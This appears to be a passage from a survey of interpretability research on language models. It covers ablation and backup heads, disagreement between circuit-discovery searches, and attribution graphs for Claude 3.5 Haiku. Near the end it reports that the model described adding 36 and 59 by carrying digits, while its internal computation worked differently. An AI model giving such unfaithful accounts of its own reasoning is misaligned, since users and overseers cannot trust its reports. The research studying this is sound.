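Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to compensate for a removed component were already counteracting it, and that the removal takes away what they were opposing rather than switching them on.

An ordinary removal can't test this because it gives only a before and an after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a'-a$, the experimenters set it to

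$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it has the partner's value. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. While the model reads the true statement, a dose of ½ sets the activation to 5 and a dose of 0 sets it to 4. Zero ablation here corresponds to a dose of −2, which gives the model a strong signal for the wrong verdict rather than removing the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but the dose can still differ from 0 on individual prompts.

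At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They did this by giving the unit the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's neuron set to the same dose, and recording how much of the verdict's margin disappeared. They found that this contribution $E$ followed an approximately straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

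The first term is what the unit contributes when the neuron carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the neuron. For example, a unit that contributes 0.2 on its own and has a $\gamma$ of −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the normal model. When the experimenter removes the neuron's signal, the unit contributes 0.2. The increase of 0.5 looks like repair, but the same formula gives the unit's contribution in both cases.

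Of the 81 units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, as in the example, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The other 16 passed the neuron's signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Because ½ and −½ lie between the fitted doses, other smooth curves might have predicted the contributions equally well. The response levelled off beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues picked the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the rest of the model.

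They repeated the experiment in GPT-2 small by varying two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the steepest among the backups was −0.13. The negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers write less.

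This is strong evidence that much of the response is gradual. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contributed more as they removed more of the name movers. But a straight line doesn't rule out an inactive backup. A unit whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose $\gamma$ is −0.5 contributes nothing in the normal model and 0.5 once the signal is removed. It fits the law exactly and is also a backup in the ordinary sense. Researchers have to measure each unit's contribution at a dose of 1 to tell whether it was already opposing the answer.

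The two methods also tend to find different components. A suppressor whose effect shrinks when the name movers are removed should get a negative score from conditional co-ablation, which ranks highly only heads whose effect grows.

### How much each mechanism repairs

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response in the same models, again using sentences about Mary and John. They split the repair into three parts: the reduced suppression from heads like the negative name mover, the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and the rescaling before the logits are computed. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling.

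A fixed opposing influence thus accounts for about a third of the repair, and possibly more. The 0.51 is a net figure for everything outside the suppressors that Gupta and colleagues identified, so it may include other fixed opposing influences, as well as large changes that cancel out.

They also deleted the main heads' output from only the backup heads' inputs in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. This hardly changed what the backups contributed. The backups responded only when the main heads' output was missing elsewhere too, so whatever triggers them probably reaches them through other components.

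Repair was less effective in larger Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data. After a removal that should have lowered the margin by 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12. One reason is that the smaller model's suppressors normally lowered the margin by 1.1 logits and the larger model's by only 0.2, so the larger model had less suppression to release.

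In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed main heads with a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits and held other heads at their normal outputs. The table shows how much the margin fell, in logits.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Loss when other heads respond freely | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
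| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Holding the backups fixed in the larger model lowered the answer's score by a further 0.30 logits, so they were still compensating for the removal even though the net repair was small. With both groups held fixed, the drop exceeded the contribution that Gupta and colleagues had removed, so some of the remaining components were making the damage worse. The response was also more spread out, with 34 heads needed to cover 90% of the positive response in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. A small net repair therefore doesn't show that a model lacks alternative pathways.

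### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours mostly disappear when their main components are removed. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between people and things as the cause of an event. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, whereas "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something like a storm. In each model they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Disrupting the circuit's 20 most important connections reduced the effect to less than a tenth of its normal size.

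Punzo and colleagues then deleted the whole circuit and searched the rest of each model for another. The best candidate recovered less than 0.05% of the effect in every model. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best candidate recovered at most 6%. They conclude that there is no strong compact backup circuit, but they don't rule out one spread over many connections or one that a different search would find.

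Their search would also have trouble finding backups like those in GPT-2 small. The backup name movers perform the last step of the task using the same information from earlier heads as the name movers, so deleting the whole circuit would delete that information too. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections led from the input to the first MLP block, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. A backup for a later step would probably need the same information. The result is good evidence against an entirely separate second circuit, but weaker evidence against alternatives for individual steps.

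### Contributions before and after the damage

When a pathway produces the right answer after a component is removed, the experiment shows that the model can use that pathway, but the pathway may not have contributed to the original output. In GPT-2 small, the eight backups contributed 0.57 to the original margin and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The extra 1.11 appears only after the removal, so an explanation of the original answer shouldn't include it. That explanation would also leave out any backup that was fully inactive before the removal.

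McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acted in the intact model or one that would have compensated for its removal. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. The components active in the intact model explain how it produced its answer, but someone who wants to delete a behaviour also needs to know about the backups, because removing the main heads may leave the behaviour almost unchanged. The same distinction matters when researchers delete a step from a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same.

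The opposite mistake is to conclude from a small drop that the removed component did little. An experimenter can avoid this by removing a head while holding every later component at its original output. The drop in the margin is then the head's direct contribution, because later components can't compensate for the removal. But this test also excludes the head's normal effects through later components, so the heads that detect the second "John" would appear to contribute almost nothing.

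## Whether repeated circuit searches agree

Wang and colleagues manually mapped the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. Researchers now often automate this work, so they can repeat a search many times and compare the results.

An automated search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and a connection links each component to every later one that reads what it wrote. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if each head counts as having three separate inputs. The best-known algorithm, ACDC (automated circuit discovery), starts with all of them and works backwards from the output. It takes one connection at a time and replaces the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the clue needed for the answer. If $M$ is the full model, $C$ the set of connections that remain and $e$ the connection under test, the algorithm deletes $e$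 when

$$\text{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e})-\text{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_C)<\tau$$

Here $p$ stands for the predicted probabilities of the next token, KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Faster methods don't test connections one by one. Some use gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once and keep the highest-scoring connections, and others train an on-off switch for each connection.

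### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find out whether language models have different circuits for rare and common words. In their task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. For each of the five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran a search on each. Repeating this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits.

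The circuits looked quite different from one another. Circuits from two searches on the same word-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.79 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. Overlaps between bands were 0.01 to 0.03 lower, so most of the variation came from repeating the search and very little from word frequency.

In the four larger models, the circuits still got between 78% and 97% of the other bands' prompts right on average. Transfer was weakest in the largest model, where circuits from the two bands of more common words got 72% right on rarer words, compared with 92% in the other direction. The circuits for rarer words had more connections, which probably explains much of the difference.

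Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked at the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits. Adding these connections to the strict core, which is shared by all five conditions, raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. Connections found only for rare words, for example, did not help mainly with rare words. A larger core, made of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, was almost as accurate as the full circuits. It closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core also contained most of the induction heads already known to be important for copying.

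To check that these tests don't make any two circuits look interchangeable, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. With one cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the text. With another, it had to answer from a table memorised during training. In six of the models, removing attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can detect separate mechanisms when the separation is this clean, but a large pretrained model may contain subtler cases.

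The accuracy of a circuit also depends on how researchers score it. The strict method keeps only the connections that the search selected. Many earlier studies used a looser method, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For the strict core in the largest model, accuracy was 12% with the strict method and about 97% with the looser one. A circuit can look nearly complete because the looser method restores connections that the search removed.

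The main pattern held in a second task, subject-verb agreement, although in one of the five models the circuits did slightly better on their own band (by 1.9 points). In both tasks, the prompt layout stayed the same. The comparison also can't show whether one connection carries different information on different prompts.

### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would write compatible documentation if they both based it on circuits.

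Mahale ran the searches on GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. The experiment varied seven defensible choices, including the objective of the search, the method of removing connections, the corrupted prompts, the score used to judge the circuit and the cut-off that sets its size. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the cut-off. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mostly lay in and whether it involved few or many components.

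The flip rate is how often two of these analyses, picked at random, disagree:

$$F = 1-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of analyses that gave statement $c$ and $N$ is 7,561. The result was 73.2%. The commonest statement, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in early layers and described the circuit as distributed over many components. The next commonest, from 28%, placed it in late layers and described the circuit as sparse. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

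Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up 18% of all pairs, and their overlap can be at most 0.1%. Size also explains most of the conflict between the two most common statements. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. It must be the most common one, about early layers and many components, because no other statement occurred often enough. These large circuits therefore account for 87% of that statement's occurrences. When Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the statement, two analyses still identified different layers 27% of the time.

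Size also distorted the comparison with chance. Across all sizes, random sets of connections gave steadier statements than the discovered circuits, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches nearly every component and so always produces the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the searches do pick up something about the model.

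The score used to judge the circuit contributed more to the rest of the disagreement than any other choice, but the flip rate would still be 59.4% even if all analysts used the same one. The random sample of prompts had almost no effect.

The exact percentages depend on which analyses passed the cut-off. One of the four scores accounts for 52% of the circuits that passed, because its circuits almost always passed while most of the others failed. The study also covers only one model, one task and the methods available in one software library.

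### Why one study found interchangeable circuits and the other did not

Mahale also tested whether different circuits get the same prompts right. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{a-a_{\text{luck}}}{1-a_{\text{luck}}}$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $a_{\text{luck}}$ is the agreement expected if the circuits succeeded and failed independently. Full agreement gives 1 and luck alone gives 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. Mahale concluded that they were functionally uncorrelated, so they couldn't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found for copying.

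The two studies differ in several ways that could produce this conflict.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copy a word from a repeated sequence | Choose between two names |
| Search | One algorithm, one threshold per model | Many combinations of methods and sizes |
| Circuit accuracy | About 80% or more in models above 70 million parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
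| Main test of function | Accuracy on other conditions' prompts | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right |

A third of Mahale's circuits have 10 connections, and these pick the right name about 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Disagreement among them is therefore weak evidence about how the full model chooses a name.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. But at that accuracy, two circuits would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance, so kappa depends almost entirely on whether they fail on the same few prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low kappa in the larger models. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same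 band. The near-zero figure is hard to interpret because circuits from the same band came from separate draws with their own test prompts, and matching up unrelated prompts would produce a kappa near zero however similar the circuits were. Even so, circuits that had passed the transfer tests scored low on the measure Mahale used to reject interchangeability.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They used the same model and task as Mahale, and separated the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly from the roughly 0.9% that it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues and three automatically discovered circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly, but reproduced only 11.4 to 41.7% of the model's errors.

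Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15% of the model's errors. At these rates, on 100,000 prompts it would make about 130 of the model's 884 errors and about 500 that the model doesn't make. The circuit and the model would give the same answer on 98.8% of prompts, but kappa between them would be only about 0.17. Two circuits could therefore share the main mechanism and still have a low kappa, because each makes its own errors when the rest of the model is missing.

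Some of the errors are systematic, however. Zhang and colleagues added 63 head outputs to the circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have read from "snack" (instead of "bone", for example), the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The usual circuit leaves out such influences because they rarely change the answer. The transfer tests on copying mostly compared overall accuracy, so they could have missed similar differences.

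The conflict is therefore weaker than it first appears. Mahale's results are good evidence that analysts can obtain very different circuits, but they give little support to the idea that GPT-2 small contains many unrelated mechanisms for choosing a name.

### Circuits that a search forces apart

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for circuits that differ. They trained on-off switches for the connections in GPT-2 small, then trained them again with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first circuit. On the task with two names, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each was 100% accurate with all other connections set to zero. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

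Other methods were also unstable. ACDC gave different circuits when it visited the heads within a layer in a different order. A gradient-based method gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several circuits for one task are active in the model during normal operation, but their removal test makes it doubtful that the first two are separate routes. Deleting the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though this removed only 96 of the second circuit's connections. Either those 96 were essential, or the second circuit fails when the remaining 30,000 or so connections are also active. The search had also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, which made this result more likely.

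The smallest circuit found has three connections and is 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. The head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to. The circuit keeps the input that determines what the head writes but removes those that determine where it attends. The head then probably attends about equally to every word. Because "John" appears twice, this would lower its score more than that of "Mary", giving the right answer by counting names. In the full model, the name movers attend mainly to "Mary", so a sufficient circuit can apparently do the task in a way the model doesn't.

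Chen and colleagues also prove that many circuits with little overlap should exist under fairly mild assumptions, including that the connections' contributions to the answer roughly add up. Suppose 20 connections each add about 1 point, and 5 points are enough for the right answer. Any five of the connections then form a sufficient circuit, which gives 15,504 possible circuits. But the model's computation is distributed across all 20 connections, so the number of circuits a search could return is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

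A stricter training objective narrows the range of circuits a search can find. When Chen and colleagues trained circuits only to pick the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.06. It rose to 0.34 when they trained circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Families of prompts

Some disagreement between circuits may reflect real differences in how the model handles different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over a set of prompts. The method starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer. To explain why each head attends to a particular word, it splits what earlier components wrote into separate directions, called signals, and finds a small set whose removal would stop the head from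 attending there. It then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two families, one for prompts where the right answer is the first name, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and one for prompts where it is the second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Other changes of wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of smaller groups that followed the wording.

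The two families in GPT-2 small use many of the same heads, but the heads can respond to different information. One of the three name movers receives very different signals depending on the order of the names. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, that mark isn't available, and the circuit relies on more general signs of repetition and sentence structure.

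These signal descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote and graded them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted better than chance. The method also stops at MLP blocks, so it doesn't explain why a block produced a particular signal.

Translating the prompts had a similar effect. In a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared components but often carried language-specific signals. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language.

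The name order also matters for the three-connection circuit. When Chen and colleagues removed its connections from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. New searches that excluded these connections found no circuit above 80% accuracy on mixed prompts, but still found circuits that worked well on a single name order. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes some of the variation between searches to different sentence templates activating different circuits. It concludes that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible because nobody can test every template.

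A model that uses different mechanisms for different prompts may still use only one on any given prompt, so this variation is not in itself redundancy. It is also consistent with the copying study, which changed the words but kept their arrangement. But a researcher who searches over mixed prompts may combine parts of several mechanisms into one circuit that the model never uses as a whole.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

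The same question arises for groups of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a Lion King riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz studied how much of such a group is necessary, using groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

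Yavuz gave three of the models two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step here leads from the film to Simba, and the second from Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is given only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while using 12 random neurons never did. A subset of the 12 was usually enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B.

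Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for the Qwen model, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, counting only questions on which the full group worked. Such pairs were much more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

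Arithmetic alone could produce this link with confidence. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can shift the margin by 0.5 logits. Overturning a lead of 2 logits takes five neurons, and the 12 include two separate sets of five. Overturning a lead of 4 takes nine, so any two successful sets must share neurons, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. In the actual models, the neurons' effects were roughly additive, though a group usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of its members' effects. The disjoint subsets are therefore weak evidence for separate routes to the answer.

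Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions. But when Yavuz ran a control that replaced their values with those from other questions about capitals, the lead hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same values on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city, and zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needs to answer at all.

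The neurons for the two-step questions did depend on the question. But values from a different two-step question still reduced the lead by 85 to 92%, so part of the original effect came from disrupting the answer rather than from inserting "Simba".

### Separating one mechanism from several

A joint experiment could show how much of the disagreement between Mahale and the copying study comes from their methods. Researchers would run both sets of searches on both tasks in the same model, and keep only circuits of equal size that recover, for example, 90% of the model's accuracy. They would then compare the circuits' margins on the same prompts, because margins provide information about every prompt, not just the few that a circuit gets wrong. If the circuits still behaved differently from one another on the two-name task but not on copying, the task would be the likely cause. Mahale's planned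 replication on Pythia-160M keeps the same task and methods, so it can test only the effect of changing the model.

Even perfectly matching circuits wouldn't show how many routes the model has. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit a model with several independent pathways, but fit equally well if the search can describe one computation in many ways. They suggest removing several circuits in a targeted way. For two circuits A and B, an experimenter could delete from the full model only the connections that the circuits don't share:

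| How the model works | Delete the connections found only in A | Delete those found only in B | Delete both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, each enough alone | Answer survives | Answer survives | Answer fails |
| One distributed computation whose parts add up | Margin falls | Margin falls | Margin falls by about the sum |
| The shared connections do the work | Little change | Little change | Little change |

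The experimenter would also have to check whether backup heads had become more active, since they could make a necessary connection look unnecessary. Existing removal tests are evidence against completely separate routes. Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits lowered accuracy to below 0.5%, and removing one of Chen and colleagues' two circuits reduced the model to guessing. But those tests also removed the connections that the circuits share, so they can't distinguish between the three possibilities in the table.

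## Tracing single prompts in large models

Researchers at Anthropic trace one output on one prompt at a time to avoid mixing mechanisms from different prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The researchers draw each result as an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output.

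### Building an attribution graph

Superposition makes neurons poor units for such a map, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with the latents of a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. It reads what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, with only a few of its latents active on any token. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the predicted outputs of that layer's block and all later ones:

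$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the latents that read it, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP block. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Each latent reads one layer, whereas a latent in the acausal crosscoders described earlier can read several. As with many sparse autoencoders, training penalizes active latents. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

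Substituting these predictions for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which on its own only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tailor the replacement model to the prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on that prompt and fix the attention patterns and layer normalization scaling factors at the values from that run. They also add the difference between each block's real and predicted output as an error term. The tailored model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the latents describe the right mechanism.

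Holding these quantities fixed makes the influence of one latent on another linear. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every direct route between the two through the residual stream and the attention heads. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a latent that promotes "Austin" might receive +3 from a "Texas" latent, +2 from a latent for naming capitals and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4.5. Error terms have no incoming edges because the graph can't explain where they come from.

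The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They scale the weights of the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. Removing the nodes with little influence usually cuts the number of nodes by about 90%, while the amount of behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and people then group those with similar roles and label the groups by hand.

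The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of latents in that model, often setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. They choose the groups and labels before they measure the effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. However, with attention held fixed, suppressing one latent almost has to weaken the next one in the chain, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph, so only the effects further along are informative. The researchers also typically try the intervention at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect.

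### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each latent does, they also recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph for 36 + 59 splits into parallel routes. One route estimates the size of the sum, with latents for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a latent for sums near 92. Another computes the last digit, with latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to latents for sums ending in 5. A third route, of intermediate precision, also contributes to the estimate. The routes combine to give 95. A rough estimate is enough because 95 is 3 away from 92, while the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away.

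Between the inputs and the sum are what the researchers call lookup-table latents, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model needs a step of this kind because a latent adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. Suppose a latent receives $u(x)$ from the first number and $v(y)$ from the second. Then

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

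If the latent is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. Lookup latents first detect particular combinations, and later latents group those with the same sum.

When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the last-digit route weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as it would if the last digits were 9 and 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 and 6 would give, so the edited model doesn't always act as if both numbers ended in the remaining digit. Suppressing the latents for the numbers' approximate sizes did not affect the last-digit route.

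These experiments are good evidence that the routes are partly independent. Each route supplies part of the answer, and the routes aren't redundant, since neither the estimate nor the last digit alone is enough to give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in a conversation. It answered 95, and they asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of latents as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

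The model's description is partly right, because it did combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. But the graph doesn't show any carrying or exact addition of the tens. Because the graph has error terms, it can't completely rule out that the model also carries a digit somewhere. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer, as reasoning written beforehand can.

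### Other accounts of arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues explained arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each promote answers fitting a simple pattern. For example, they classified one neuron in layer 30 as promoting results from 4 to 6 and results that match the pattern "005". These rules are approximate, since the ten numbers this neuron promotes most include 5, 005 and 05, but also 948 and 891, which fit neither pattern.

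Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoder latents, and also described how the rules connect. Almost no latent represented the full answer until the last layers. The model still got every two-digit sum in their test right, so a combination of rough rules can be reliable.

At about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers with components that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. They concluded that models add with a version of the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, since a latent for the last digit tracks the remainder after division by 10. But some important latents respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, a pattern that remainders can't describe.

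The large number of lookup latents may partly result from the method. Shi and colleagues describe a later, preliminary proposal from Anthropic researchers to represent such a computation with linear maps, each active on a small set of inputs, instead of a separate latent for each sum. This could reduce what looks like a long list of memorised cases to a few operations.

Heuristics are less reliable in some longer problems. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, discusses a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which models did arithmetic without writing out the steps. The models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked on problems with a fixed layout, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

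### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, which combine with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Other edges lead directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

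Lindsey and colleagues found strong evidence for the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing experiment, they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", even though the prompt mentioned Dallas.

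The evidence about the direct route is weaker. The swap shows that a strong signal for another state can override this route, but not how much the route contributed to the original answer or whether it would be enough alone. Pushing latents to negative values doesn't show this either, because it steers the model away from Texas instead of just removing the Texas step. To establish redundancy, an experimenter would have to get "Austin" both after removing only the Texas step and after removing only the direct route.

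Lindsey and colleagues found several routes on almost every prompt they examined, and the routes often have different effects. For example, when the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays the sport" promote sports in general and the name promotes basketball. Suppressing either group of latents greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but affected the other group less, so the routes are parallel even though the answer depends heavily on both.

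Researchers using other methods, including Yavuz in a study of groups of neurons, also find that models answer two-step questions with a mixture of steps and shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which early layers identified the intermediate answer and later layers used it. In another study they review, models represented the intermediate answer internally when they reasoned in steps, but skipped it on questions that allowed a shortcut. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed the shortcuts. A graph for the Dallas prompt therefore can't show how a model answers two-step questions in general.

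### Working backwards from a supplied answer

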